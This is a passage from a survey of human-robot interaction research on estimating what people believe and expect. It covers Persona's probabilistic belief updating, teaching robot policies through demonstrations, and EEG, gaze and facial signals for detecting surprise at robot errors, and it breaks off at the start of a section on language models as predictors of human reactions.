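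*SNAPE-PM* (Robrecht, Kowalski and Kopp, 2025) comes closer to tracking what a person knows. Its program explains a board game and estimates how well the listener has understood each fact, as well as the listener's expertise, mental load, attention and willingness to cooperate. It took about 135 rounds to explain the game to a simulated listener who gave mostly positive feedback, and about 482 for one who struggled. The listeners were programs that chose their feedback at random with fixed probabilities, so these results show that the system adapts, but not that it judges people correctly.

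In *User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI*, Fukuchi and Yamada (2024) kept the labelling model's central idea, predicting the effect of an explanation before giving it, and tested the chosen explanations on new people. They used a simulated stock market in which an AI system predicted price changes and could justify its predictions with any combination of three images and six short texts, which gives 512 possible explanations. A trained model predicted how each combination would change a person's order, and the program chose the one that should bring the order closest to the AI's recommendation.

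When the AI was right 75% of the time, the 39 people who received these explanations generally made more money than earlier participants who had seen all the explanations or only those for the likeliest outcome. When it was right a third of the time, no better than chance, the 35 people who received them did worse than those who had seen everything. The program was designed to get people to agree with the AI, which is useful only when the AI is right. A labelling model has a similar weakness, because it is designed to make the robot's behaviour look expected whether or not it is sensible.

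In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write hints that should lead people to correct decisions. Participants judged whether a short text was by a person or an AI, using hints about what to look for. The researchers trained a predictor on 21,263 decisions by 2,452 volunteers, then used it to train the language model.

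They also made the comparisons missing from the warehouse study. On texts the predictor hadn't seen, its log loss (lower is better) was 0.57, compared with 0.67 for a version that ignored the hints and about 0.69 for guessing 50% every time. Most of the predictor's improvement over guessing therefore came from the hints. Comparing two hints for the same text was harder. The predictor picked the more helpful one 64.1% of the time, counting ties as half right, and 72.4% of the time when their effects differed by at least 25 percentage points.

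The trained model was accurate enough to be useful. In an experiment with 1,277 people, those who read its hints were right 63.8% of the time, compared with 50.2% for those who saw only the text. When the researchers trained the predictor on a language model's decisions instead of people's, its hints raised accuracy to only 55.2%.

Part of the gain probably came from hints that gave away the answer. About 81% of the trained model's hints for AI-written texts pointed to features that people associate with AI, compared with less than 40% for the other methods. Such hints are acceptable when the aim is a correct answer, but they make the gain weak evidence that readers understood more.

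Shu and colleagues' predictor describes an average reader, so, like the first labelling model, it has difficulty with different kinds of user. It also needed thousands of volunteers and a correct answer for every text. A warehouse with a handful of employees couldn't supply that many labels, and nobody could mark an employee's surprise as right or wrong in the same way.

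## Updating the estimate during a dialogue: the Persona study

Once a robot has explained something, its estimate of the person's beliefs is out of date. If a search robot tells its commander that a corridor is open, its next explanation should account for what the commander has heard. The simplest way to update the estimate is to assume that the person accepts every message and add the message's facts. Model reconciliation already depends on this rule. When Chakraborti and colleagues corrected a player's map in their 2018 study, they knew what the new map contained but couldn't be sure that the player believed it.

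A real commander may doubt the message, forget it by the next day, or draw conclusions that the robot never stated. For example, a commander who hears that one corridor has collapsed may stop trusting the corridors next to it.

### Conclusions that go beyond the message

Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025), in *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, examined how much people change their minds when new information contradicts what they believe. In one problem, the starting beliefs include a rule, that worried people find it difficult to concentrate, and a fact, that a certain person is worried. Participants then learn that this person can concentrate perfectly well. Giving up either belief would remove the contradiction, but the researchers count giving up the fact as the smaller change because the rule covers many more cases.

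In the first experiment, 62 people made up their own explanations for such contradictions, and 83% of the explanations implied a change to a rule. In the second, 60 people read an explanation, for instance that people with good coping strategies can still concentrate, and chose which statements to keep, alter or discard. Of the 483 revisions the researchers could classify, 413 (85.5%) went beyond the smallest change. The explanations described exceptions to the rules, and the researchers told participants that the source was trustworthy, so participants who revised a rule were believing what they had read.

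The third experiment is better evidence that people change more of their beliefs than they need to. The researchers replaced each general rule with several statements about particular cases, so participants could change one and leave the others alone. In the simplest problems, one change was enough, but people made 2.14 on average. In the hardest, two changes were enough, but they made 3.81. A robot that assumed people simply accept what it tells them would record the fact it had stated and miss the other changes they made.

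These were short everyday problems that did not involve a robot, so the averages may not apply to beliefs about one. *Human-Aware Belief Revision* (2024), which reports two similar experiments, proposes a framework for revising a model of a person in this broader way. Vasileiou and colleagues still describe building such a framework as future work.

### A probability for each set of beliefs

*Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2025) presents Persona, a method that replaces the single estimate of a person's beliefs with a probability for each of many candidate sets of beliefs. It works on dialogues in which an AI system and a person take turns presenting arguments.

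Each candidate marks every statement in a shared vocabulary as true or false, and all candidates start with the same probability. An argument has premises and a claim that follows from them, and it holds in a candidate if its premises are true there. Suppose someone presents argument A and the person thinks it has probability p of being true. The new probability of candidate m is

P′(m) = p · P(m) / P(A), if A holds in m

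P′(m) = (1 − p) · P(m) / (1 − P(A)), if it doesn't

where P(A) is the total probability of the candidates in which A holds. The candidates that agree with the argument now share p between them, and the others share 1 − p. Within each group, the proportions stay the same. If p is 1, every candidate that contradicts the argument drops to zero, as it would if the person accepted the message outright.

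Persona gets p from the confidence that the person states, but it doesn't take the number at face value. Tang and colleagues draw on prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under uncertainty, which holds that people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. If σ is the stated confidence, then

p = ½ + ½ · [(σ − s) / (1 − s)]^(1/r), if σ > s

p = ½ − ½ · [(s − σ) / s]^(1/r), if σ ≤ s

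Both parameters vary from person to person. The first, s, is the confidence someone states when they think an argument is as likely to be true as false. The second, r, is at least 1, and higher values mean the person's ratings cluster more closely around s. When s is 0.5 and r is 1, p equals σ.

Suppose two people both rate an argument at 0.6, and r is 1.5 for both. The first person's s is 0.5, which gives a p of 0.67, so this person leans towards accepting the argument. The second person's s is 0.7, which means they say 0.7 when undecided. Their rating of 0.6 therefore expresses doubt, and their p is only 0.36.

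### Two arguments and eight candidates

The paper works through an example with three statements, a, b and c, which give 2³ = 8 candidates. It leaves the letters without meanings, but they could describe a search robot and its commander:

- a: the robot's route is the best one
- b: the east corridor is open
- c: the robot can clear rubble

The robot argues that the east corridor is open and that, if it is open, the route is the best one. This argument holds in two of the eight candidates, m₁ and m₂. The commander's confidence is 0.6, which gives p = 0.67 when s is 0.5 and r is 1.5. The two candidates get 0.335 each, and the other six share the remaining 0.33.

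The commander replies that the robot can't clear rubble, and that if it can't, the route isn't the best. The example gives this argument a probability of 0.9. It holds in m₃ and m₄, which now get 0.45 each. The other six share 0.1 in proportion to their previous probabilities, so m₁ gets

0.335 / (2 × 0.335 + 4 × 0.055) × 0.1 = 0.038

| Candidates | At the start | After the robot's argument | After the commander's reply |
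|---|---|---|---|
| m₁ and m₂ (robot's argument holds) | 0.125 each | 0.335 each | 0.038 each |
| m₃ and m₄ (commander's argument holds) | 0.125 each | 0.055 each | 0.45 each |
| m₅ to m₈ (neither holds) | 0.125 each | 0.055 each | 0.006 each |

The estimated probability that the commander thinks the corridor is open (b) is the sum of the probabilities of the candidates in which b is true. It rises from 50% to 78% after the robot's argument, then falls to 53% after the reply, even though the commander never disputed that the corridor was open. A robot using this estimate might tell the commander again that the corridor is open.

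This happens because each probability applies to a whole argument. Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2024), who introduced the approach in *Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues*, acknowledge that a low rating doesn't show whether the person doubts a premise or the conclusion. A robot that stated one fact at a time would largely avoid the problem.

### The study

To test Persona, Tang and colleagues recruited 200 people to discuss whether Luminara Gardens, a fictional venue, would suit a company's team-building event. They kept the data from 184 who passed checks on attention and coherence. Each person had four or five rounds with an AI assistant called Blitzcrank. In each round, they read an argument from the assistant, rated their confidence in the argument on a five-point scale from 0.1 to 0.9, and chose one of three counterarguments. They then ranked four perspectives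 on the venue, which served as the candidate models.

For each person, Persona tried 72 combinations of s and r and kept the one whose rankings best matched that person's in the earlier rounds. It then compared that combination's ranking in the next round with the person's, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

The study compared Persona with three simpler versions. One used the same s and r for every participant, and another was a plain Bayesian update that took stated confidence as the probability. The third, adapted from earlier work by Anthony Hunter, accepted every argument outright. The table gives the percentage of participants for whom the correlation was at least 0.75.

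| Round | Persona | Same s and r for everybody | Plain Bayesian update | Accept every argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.5 | 35.3 | 32.6 | 26.1 |
| 3 | 39.1 | 35.9 | 35.3 | 25.0 |
| 4 | 40.8 | 33.7 | 38.0 | 24.5 |
| 5 | 46.7 | 45.1 | 45.1 | 33.7 |

With four perspectives and no ties, a correlation this high means that the two rankings are identical or differ only by a swap of two neighbours. A random ranking would reach it about 17% of the time. Persona did much better than chance, but reached it for fewer than half of the participants in every round.

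The clearest result is that accepting every argument works badly. In round 2, it produced a ranking close to the reverse of the person's own for 14% of participants, compared with 6% for Persona. A debate is a harsh test of the rule, though, because each counterargument contradicts the argument before it, and accepting both means discarding candidates that are needed later. The rule should do less damage when a robot reports facts to someone who has little reason to dispute them.

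The case for personal parameters is weaker. Persona was significantly better than the other two simpler versions in rounds 2 to 4, but not in round 5 (p = 0.640 against shared parameters and 0.426 against the plain update). It led the plain update by nine people in round 2 and five in round 4. The one-sided p-value against the plain update was 0.047 in both rounds, so only the round 3 result would remain significant after a standard correction for testing four rounds.

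Personalising also takes time. Parameters fitted to three rounds predicted the fourth significantly better than those fitted to one or two, and a visitor who asks a robot a single question would not supply that much data.

The researchers also tested how well each method estimated people's belief in individual arguments. Persona did no better than the plain update (p = 0.569), and using the same s and r for everybody was significantly worse than making no adjustment. This matters for a robot because its explanations have to target particular beliefs. On this evidence, a designer could keep the probabilities and leave out the weighting function.

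The 2024 study had found a similar advantage for weighting with a single parameter, γ. It kept 143 of 150 participants, who had up to three rounds each. With weighting, 55% of the correlations were at least 0.75, compared with 50% for the same update without it. How much the conversion changed a rating depended on γ. "Average trust", which counted as 0.5, became a probability of 0.57 when γ was 0.7 but 0.94 when γ was 0.4. In that study, Tang and colleagues applied the weighting only to Blitzcrank's arguments. They took people's certainty about their own arguments from the wording, so "There is no doubt that" counted as 0.9.

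### From a venue to a robot

Participants judged a venue, Luminara Gardens, rather than a robot's plan, and their opinions of it don't show which route they would expect a robot to take. Tang and colleagues leave applications in planning to future work. A planning model would also need many more statements. Twenty facts that can each be true or false give more than a million possible combinations, far too many for anyone to rank.

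The candidates were also fixed. The researchers wrote the four perspectives and the counterarguments, so participants couldn't raise a concern that wasn't on the list. In an open conversation, a program would first have to translate people's words into logic, which the researchers also leave to future work. If a commander held a belief that the robot's vocabulary couldn't express, the same problem would arise as when a robot asks questions to narrow down its candidates and the commander's true model isn't among them.

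Persona's reliance on ratings is a bigger obstacle. The update needs p, which comes from the person's reaction to an argument they have already heard. But a robot choosing an explanation has to predict the effect of a message it hasn't sent. It could guess p from earlier ratings, but the study didn't test this. A labelling model can predict the reaction, though it doesn't identify the beliefs behind it.

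Rating every statement would also be tiresome in the middle of a rescue. Robrecht and colleagues' board-game explainer uses feedback that takes less effort to give. Positive feedback on the last fact, such as a brief acknowledgement, raises the program's estimate of how well the listener understood it, and a question that shows confusion lowers the estimate. But a listener may acknowledge a fact out of politeness without having understood it.

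### Checking the update with a test

A robot can check what somebody has learned by asking them to predict its behaviour. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, used this method to teach people how a delivery robot weighs crossing mud against taking extra steps. The robot's penalty for crossing mud is three times its penalty for one action, and it earns a reward for recharging. It explains itself through demonstrations rather than messages.

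The program represents a belief about the robot as a list of weights, w, one for each feature of a path. If μ counts the features along a path, a demonstration implies that

w · (μ_robot − μ_expected) ≥ 0

for someone who expected a different path. Suppose the robot makes a two-action detour around mud that the person expected it to cross. The condition becomes −w_mud + 2w_action ≥ 0, so mud must be at least twice as costly as an action. If the robot later drives through mud to avoid a longer detour, that puts an upper limit on the cost.

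The program keeps many candidate beliefs in a particle filter, which gives each one a weight and updates it as evidence comes in. After a demonstration, candidates that satisfy the condition are equally plausible, and the others lose weight according to how badly they violate it. This allows for the possibility that the person misunderstood the demonstration. The robot then shows the person a new map and asks which path the robot would take. If the answer is wrong, the program corrects its estimate and chooses another demonstration to address the mistake.

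Lee and colleagues recruited 206 people and analysed data from 204, in three equal groups. One group saw a fixed series of demonstrations, chosen on the assumption that people learned each lesson. A second also took tests and saw the right answers. The third had the same tests and answers, plus extra demonstrations and tests after mistakes. The researchers measured regret, the reward lost by following the path a person predicted instead of the robot's best path. Regret averaged 0.42 for the first group, 0.29 for the second and 0.24 for the third. The difference between the first and third groups was significant (p = 0.027), and most of it came from the harder of the two tasks.

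This is good evidence against assuming that people have learned whatever a robot has shown them. It is weaker evidence for the particle filter, because the third group also had more practice and feedback. The second group's average was much closer to the third's than to the first's, though it didn't differ significantly from either. The study measured how well people predicted the robot, but not how well the filter predicted people's mistakes.

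In a follow-up with the same kinds of task, *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025), 25 participants explained their answers. Fifteen mostly wrote about costs and trade-offs, which Narayan takes as support for the filter's assumption that people infer costs. These participants also generally made better predictions. The other ten mostly copied earlier demonstrations, restated the task, described how confused or confident they felt, or gave answers that fitted no category. A filter built on this assumption could model their beliefs incorrectly.

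### What people remember

Narayan tested the participants again 24 to 36 hours later, and 30 of the 39 returned. Those who had explained their reasoning or corrected deliberately wrong examples got slightly more answers right on average than they had the day before, and the control group got slightly fewer. None of the differences between the groups was significant, and each group had only 8 to 12 people by then. The results show no sharp drop in memory after one day, but people who had forgotten the most may have been less likely to return.

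A longer study suggests that people may miss much of an explanation. Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Mental Models*, followed 31 nursing staff in a rehabilitation unit where a robot patrolled for five weeks and sent alerts about falls and other hazards. Nineteen of them answered the same questions immediately before and after a hands-on tutorial. On features that the tutorial had explained, the share of correct answers rose from 0.13 to 0.42. A robot that assumed the staff had accepted every explanation would have estimated 1. The gap is large, although the exact figure is uncertain because only two questions covered these features.

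Staff who had worked with the robot for at least a month scored 0.37 on features they could have learned about, compared with 0.30 for those who had worked with it for up to a week (p = 0.48). These scores don't isolate the effect of forgetting, because they include features that staff could learn about by watching the robot, and because different people answered at different times due to shift changes and holidays.

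People judged their own understanding poorly. On features the tutorial hadn't covered, their self-rating rose from 0.16 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, while their accuracy barely changed. Later, staff who had spent more hours logged in to the robot's app tended to feel they understood more about features they'd had no chance to learn about (r = 0.30), but to answer fewer questions about them correctly (r = −0.40). Asking "Do you understand?" could therefore make a robot's estimate of what people know worse.

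*Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* includes forgetting in the estimate. After each explanation, a language model lists what the user has learned, and the program stores each item with the date. When the user asks a related question, the program calculates the probability that they still remember an item as

P = e^(−λt)

where t is the time since the explanation and λ sets how fast people forget. With an invented λ of 0.02 per day, P would be 87% after a week and 55% after 30 days. The robot gives a shorter explanation if the user probably remembers the related facts. In simulated conversations, the best version shortened explanations on familiar topics by 39% after a week and 26% after a month, and hardly shortened those on new topics.

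The simulations show that the program adapts as its designers intended, but the designers choose λ and haven't compared the curve with what people actually remember. The curve also starts at 1, which is only right if the user took in everything the language model listed. If it started at 0.42, the hospital staff's score right after their tutorial, it would fall to 23% after 30 days with the same λ, instead of 55%. A short quiz after the first explanation would give the robot a better starting value.

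## Brain and body signals that something was unexpected

Quizzes and ratings take people's time, and the hospital staff often misjudged their own understanding. Sensors could avoid both problems by recording how a person's brain or body reacts while the robot works. If the readings were good enough, they could replace the labels that users gave deliberately in the warehouse study.

### What the sensors measure

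Electroencephalography (EEG) measures small voltage changes through electrodes on the scalp. Changes that follow an event at a fairly fixed delay are called event-related potentials. One is the P300, a positive wave roughly 300 milliseconds after a rare or surprising event. Another is the error-related potential, which follows anything the person perceives as an error, including someone else's mistake. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*, a review, describes a negative wave that peaks about 230 to 250 milliseconds after a person sees someone else make a mistake. Researchers first recorded it at the centre of the scalp.

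These waves are small compared with the brain's other activity, so laboratories usually average many trials to see them, but a robot has to recognise one from a single trial.

Cameras and eye trackers pick up slower reactions. *Gazing at Failure* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2025) reviews earlier studies in which people smiled, lowered their brows, talked more and looked at the robot more often when it made an error. In the paper's own experiment with 27 people, gaze also depended on the type of failure. When the robot froze, people shifted their gaze more and looked at the robot more. When it put a piece in the wrong place, their gaze moved between objects in a more predictable pattern.

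### A headset and a block that somebody wants

*Alternative Modes of Interaction in Proximal Human-in-the-Loop Operation of Robots* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) describes a system designed for factories, where sensors could be built into the helmets and goggles that workers already wear. The system displays the robot's intentions as holograms and reads the worker's brain activity through an Emotiv EPOC+, a consumer EEG headset.

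To detect sudden events, the researchers trained a support vector machine, a program that learns a boundary between categories, on labelled EEG recordings. When the program recognises an event, it sends the robot a command. In one demonstration, a person stops the robot's arm by blinking deliberately. The researchers also wanted to detect involuntary reactions, so they had a robot spell a word of the person's choice with lettered blocks and looked for a P300 when the robot picked a wrong letter.

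Chakraborti and colleagues report mixed results and give no accuracy figures. They blame the headset, which has no electrodes over the central area where the P300 appears. The four channels they used for sudden events were all towards the front of the head. They were moving to other headsets when they wrote the paper.

The system also uses slower changes in mood. The headset's software estimates five states, including stress and excitement. The researchers combined these two into a reward R^H, in which excitement counts as positive and stress as negative, and added it to the reward for the task, R^T:

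R = R^T + R^H

In their demonstration, the robot has to build a tower from three of six coloured blocks. The blocks are interchangeable to the robot, but the person needs one of them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that any finished tower earns 10 points and the person's stress subtracts 3 if the robot takes the block they need. A tower with that block then earns only 7 points, so the robot should learn to use the other blocks.

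Learning this from scratch would take too many repetitions with a person, so the researchers first trained the robot in simulation, using only R^T and a trial-and-error method called Q-learning. After about 800 rounds, it could build a tower in the minimum of five steps, and it started from this training when working with a person. In early results, the robot tried new plans in response to stress, but it didn't always settle on a stable one. The researchers had not yet run a controlled evaluation.

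Even if the system had worked perfectly, it would have learned little about M_h^R. The person's need for the block is part of M^H, their own model of the task. They may know exactly what the robot is about to do and still be annoyed by it. The robot would behave the same way towards someone who wrongly believed that it would damage the block, although only that person needs an explanation.

The system also attributes each reading to the action the robot is carrying out at the time. It may pick the wrong action if stress builds up slowly, or an unrelated one if a phone call upsets the worker.

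Later researchers have also added brain signals to the reward. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) uses error-related potentials to train a seven-joint robot arm to reach past obstacles. The arm learned faster with this feedback than with the task reward alone, and with some weightings of the feedback it sometimes succeeded more often too. This is evidence that brain signals can help train a robot, but the robot didn't have to work out what anyone believes.

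### Accuracy in controlled studies

In Freiburg, Welke, Behncke and colleagues (2017) used much better equipment than the consumer headset. For *Brain Responses During Robot-Error Observation*, they recorded from 128 scalp positions in a shielded cabin while people watched short videos. In one experiment, a robot arm either poured orange juice into a cup or spilled it. In the other, a humanoid or a non-humanoid robot either lifted a ball or failed to.

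In *The role of robot design in decoding error-related information from EEG signals*, Behncke, Schirrmeister and colleagues (2018) applied a deep neural network to recordings from 12 people who each watched at least 800 of the ball videos. The design matches that of the earlier ball experiment, and the team acknowledges Welke's help in creating the data, so the recordings are probably the same.

In *Continuous ErrP detections during multimodal human-robot interaction* (Kim, Maurus and colleagues, 2022), a simulated humanoid announced that it would choose a spanner, a screwdriver or a hammer, so people knew which tool to expect. It then pointed either to that tool or to another one. While the arm moved, a program checked people's brain signals for error-related potentials every 0.05 seconds.

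| Study | Robot's error | People analysed | Accuracy (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welke and colleagues | Spills juice | 5 | 62.1% (mean) |
| Welke and colleagues | Fails to lift a ball | 11 | 53.2% (mean) |
| Behncke and colleagues | Fails to lift a ball | 12 | 64.8% for the humanoid, 64.0% for the other robot (medians) |
| Kim and colleagues | Points to the wrong tool | 9 | 91% (mean) |

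The Freiburg results are well below 80%, the level that Welke and colleagues cite as good enough to improve most brain-computer interfaces. Even so, the 2017 figures may be too high, because they come from the time intervals and frequency bands that worked best.

It's also unclear what the programs were detecting. Spilled juice looks different from poured juice, so a program could be responding to how the brain processes the picture rather than to the person's judgement of it. Welke and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that successful and failed grabs also looked different, and the programs still had trouble telling them apart. In the 2018 analysis, the network identified which robot a person was watching 78.3% of the time, so the recordings contained more information about the robot's appearance than about whether it had failed. Roughly half of the videos showed errors, so people also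 had little reason to be surprised by one.

The tool experiment largely avoids the problem of appearance. Pointing to the hammer is correct after the robot has said "hammer" and wrong after it has said "spanner", so the movement alone doesn't show whether the robot made a mistake. But the researchers trained a separate program for each person and scored it only during a two-second period when the arm's direction was clear. Accuracy ranged from 80% to 97% across people. The robot didn't use the signals to correct itself.

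Even a detector with 91% accuracy would raise many false alarms if surprises were rare. In the warehouse study, about 7% of the labels in a test sample were "unexpected". Suppose a detector checks 1,000 steps, of which 70 are unexpected, and is equally accurate on expected and unexpected steps. At 64% accuracy, it would detect 45 of the unexpected steps and raise 335 false alarms. At 91%, it would detect 64 and raise 84 false alarms, so more than half of its alarms would still be wrong.

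### Eyes, faces and voices

Eye tracking is easier to use than EEG, but it has similar difficulties outside a carefully timed experiment. *Real-Time Detection of Robot Failures Using Gaze Dynamics in Collaborative Tasks* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2025) analysed the gaze of 26 people solving puzzles with a robot that sometimes froze for 15 seconds or put a piece in the wrong place. When the program was given the start time of a failure, five seconds of gaze data were enough to detect freezing with about 90% accuracy and misplaced pieces with about 80%. When it monitored gaze continuously, the most accurate version reached only about 60%.

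*Predicting When and What to Explain From Multimodal Eye Tracking* describes a study in which people cooked with a software agent in a virtual kitchen. A program used their gaze and information about the task to predict whether they were confused or the agent was making errors. People need help with the task when they are confused, and an explanation of the agent's decision when it makes an error. The predictions worked best with three to five seconds of data. A robot could use these predictions to choose the type of explanation, but it would still need to work out which fact to include.

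Facial reactions are harder to interpret. The ERR@HRI challenges invite teams to detect robot errors from people's behaviour, using shared data. *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 edition, which supplied webcam recordings from two earlier studies. In the first study, 45 people watched videos of robots and humans, most of which showed failures. The organisers' program used each person's face to predict whether the video showed a failure. Its balanced accuracy, which gives failures and ordinary videos equal weight, was 50.4%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

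In the second study, 29 people watched videos that stopped before the outcome and predicted whether things would end well or badly. These predictions are more relevant to M_h^R because they record what people expected. The organisers' program inferred them from people's faces with a balanced accuracy of 57.2%. Three teams beat the organisers' programs in at least one part of the challenge, but the organisers don't report the teams' scores.

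Such signals are difficult to use because people show some of the same reactions when the robot is not making an error. *Signal or 'Noise'* (Stiber, Khan and colleagues, 2026) recorded 49 people using a coffee-making robot in a university hallway over about three weeks. People reacted to 42 of the robot's 43 errors, which suggests that reactions are common enough to be useful. But they smiled during 60% of the errors and, at other times, in 62% of the interactions. Shocked expressions were more informative, appearing during 23% of the errors and, at other times, in only 3% of the interactions.

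People's comments were more specific. One person objected when the robot picked up the coffee capsule first, because they would have put the cup in place first. That objection shows a belief about the order of two actions, which a planner could represent. People in groups volunteered information about 96% of the errors they saw, while people on their own did so for 15%. A microphone may therefore reveal more than a camera when people are together, but not when the robot has a single user.

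### Why surprise doesn't identify a belief

The coffee robot sometimes took two cups instead of one, so that a full cup wouldn't be too hot to hold. Some people thought this was an error. Suppose a sensor detects a customer's surprise at the second cup. The customer may not know that one cup gets too hot, or may think that the robot has misheard the order and is making two coffees. Calling these beliefs m and m′, the robot can compare them using Bayes' rule:

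P(m | signal) / P(m′ | signal) = [P(signal | m) / P(signal | m′)] · [P(m) / P(m′)]

If the second cup is equally surprising under both beliefs, the first ratio on the right is 1, and the robot learns nothing from the signal about which belief the customer holds.

A surprised customer may not hold a false belief. When a robot drops a ball, it surprises even people who understand the robot perfectly, because the plan in the robot's own model, M^R, didn't include dropping the ball either. Model reconciliation then has no belief to correct, except perhaps in someone who thought the robot's grip never slipped. The robot should pick up the ball and perhaps apologise.

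A lack of surprise can be just as misleading. Some people who had seen the coffee robot fail expected it to fail again, and reacted when it didn't. "Oh it worked this time", one said. If the robot had failed again, they might have shown little surprise, and a program might have inferred that they understood how the robot was meant to work.

Brain signals may not distinguish unexpected actions from unwelcome ones either. *Slip or fallacy?*, a study of pianists, cites experiments suggesting that expectation alone can explain differences in one brain response to other people's actions. Researchers had attributed these differences to whether the action was right or wrong. If so, the response could help a robot learn what people expect but couldn't show whether the robot had made a mistake. *Sharing errors with human and non-human agents*, a brain-scan study, similarly notes that errors and violated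 expectations activate some of the same regions.

Several signals can reveal more than one if the robot already has a list of possible beliefs. In the earlier rescue example, where refuelling surprised 90% of type E supervisors and 10% of type B, one label raised the probability of type E from 50% to 90%. Now suppose the robot relies on a detector that is right 65% of the time. The probability of an alarm is

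0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.62 for type E

0.1 × 0.65 + 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.38 for type B

so an alarm raises the probability of type E only from 50% to 62%. With a detector that is right 91% of the time, it would rise to 83%. Further signals at other steps could narrow down the type, provided that the person belongs to one of the types on the list and the surprise doesn't come from a malfunction.

### Separating a false belief from a plain error

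An experiment that controls both what people believe and what the robot does could test whether sensors can distinguish these causes. With the coffee robot, researchers would tell a random half of participants that it normally takes two cups, and let the others believe it takes one. Each group would then see the robot work as designed and see it drop a capsule.

| | Robot takes two cups, as designed | Robot drops a capsule |
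|---|---|---|
| Person knows that it takes two | Little surprise | Surprise at an error |
| Person thinks that it takes one | Surprise caused by a false belief | Surprise at an error |

The researchers could train a program to distinguish the two kinds of surprise and test it on new people. They could then explain the second cup to half of the people it had surprised, and show both halves the same events again. The explanation should reduce surprise at the second cup but not at the dropped capsule. The half who got no explanation would show how much of the change came from repetition.

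To test whether a signal can identify a particular belief, the experiment would also need people who hold different false beliefs but are surprised by the same action. If the program couldn't tell these people apart, the robot would still have to ask them what they believed.

No robot study appears to have used this design. The tool experiment controlled what people expected, but every violated expectation was also a mistake by the robot. *Effects of trait empathy and expectation on the processing of observed actions* (Albrecht and Bellebaum, 2020) examines how expectation affects brain responses to observed actions, but not with robots.

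*ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (Cao, Parreira and colleagues, 2025) labelled errors and violated expectations separately in about 16 hours of conversations between 42 people and either a social robot or a voice assistant. Two coders marked 414 departures from the system's design and 224 mismatches with what the user seemed to expect. The coders counted a mismatch only when the user interrupted to correct the system, so they would have missed users who were confused but said nothing. An interruption also doesn't show whether the user's belief was false, because the system may have made an error.

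The organisers' programs found 39.5% of the departures from the design, with 163 false alarms, and 29.0% of the mismatches, with 97 false alarms. The second program classified about 97% of short stretches of conversation correctly, but only about 3% of them contained a mismatch, so a program that never detected anything would have scored about the same.

Researchers can also measure what people expect before the robot acts. In *Do You See what I See?*, people watched a video in which someone moved a ball from one container to another while a curtain hung in front of a robot. The robot then pointed to the ball with one of its arms. The researchers recorded which arm people looked at before the robot moved. People should look at the arm nearer the new container if they think the robot saw the ball move, and at the other arm if they think it didn't.

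This is a robot version of the false-belief task. A glance can distinguish the two beliefs because the researchers arranged the scene so that each belief predicts a different movement. A planner could arrange a scene in the same way to test a belief it was unsure about, as Grover and colleagues did with questions, though the person would need something visible to look at for each possible answer.

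### Calibration, timing and privacy

*Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) notes that many EEG systems must be calibrated for each new user or adapt during use, which makes them hard to deploy widely. In the tool experiment, each person's program learned from 378 episodes of at least nine seconds each, or nearly an hour of watching the robot. The Freiburg sessions took five to seven hours, including preparation and breaks. A factory might accept an hour of calibration for a permanent employee, but a visitor who only needs the robot briefly wouldn't.

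The robot also has to work out which event caused a reaction. Chakraborti and colleagues say that perhaps the biggest obstacle to using event-related potentials across a wide range of tasks is the need to know exactly when an event happened. The time is easier to identify when a robot announces a tool and points to it than when it carries out a long plan, during which people may notice a problem at different moments. Visible reactions can also come late. People took an average of 18.8 seconds to react to the coffee robot's errors, and by then the robot might have moved on to another action.

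Timing can also make a detector look better than it is. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examined programs that predict a robot's failures from its own observations and actions. A clock with no sensors matched or exceeded the balanced accuracy of one such program on four of five tasks. Failed attempts often took longer, so the clock could identify them from elapsed time alone. Studies of human reactions need to rule out the same shortcut when a failure prolongs the task, as it did in the puzzle experiments.

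People can't hide an involuntary reaction as easily as they can decline to answer a question. The 2017 factory system would share workers' estimated stress levels with robots and display them on a dashboard that a floor manager could use. A manager might then treat a worker's stress as a sign of poor performance, even if the robot had caused it. Facial recordings also identify the people in them. The organisers of the 2025 challenge released only measurements from the recordings, such as facial movements and features of speech. In 2026, they released the videos to teams that signed an agreement restricting their use.

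## Language models as predictors of trust and social approval

The most accurate brain-signal detector needed nearly an hour of recordings from each person, and a labelling model needs people to judge the robot's steps. A large language model might need neither, because it has already been trained on vast amounts of text, much of it by people describing what they trust, what they find rude and what surprises them. In *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, Zhang and Soh (2023) tested whether such a model could predict a person's reaction to a robot "zero-shot" (without training examples for the task) and without any data from that person.

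### Turning a scene into a prediction

Zhang and Soh want the probability of a reaction z, such as a level of trust, given the current state of the world s and the history of the interaction h. The language models they used only accept text, so a function f first converts the scene into a written prompt:

x = f(s, h, 𝒜)

where 𝒜 is the set of people and robots present. The prompt also includes what researchers told participants in the original experiment, and it ends with a question. The language model then gives p_l(z | x), which the robot uses in place of the true probability p(z | s, h).

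One prompt describes a living room with six people, four of them standing in a group with a radius of 0.92 metres. The question is how socially appropriate it is for the robot to vacuum in the direction it is facing, and the answers range from A (very inappropriate) to E (very appropriate).

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Since each answer is a single letter, a program can read the probabilities of the five letters as a distribution over people's reactions. Suppose the probabilities of A to E are 5%, 10%, 20%, 45% and 20%. If A counts as 1 and E as 5, the predicted average rating is 3.65, and a predicted 15% of people would find the vacuuming inappropriate (A or B). This method treats the model's uncertainty about the next letter as disagreement among people, though the uncertainty may not reflect such disagreement.

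### Accuracy against purpose-built models

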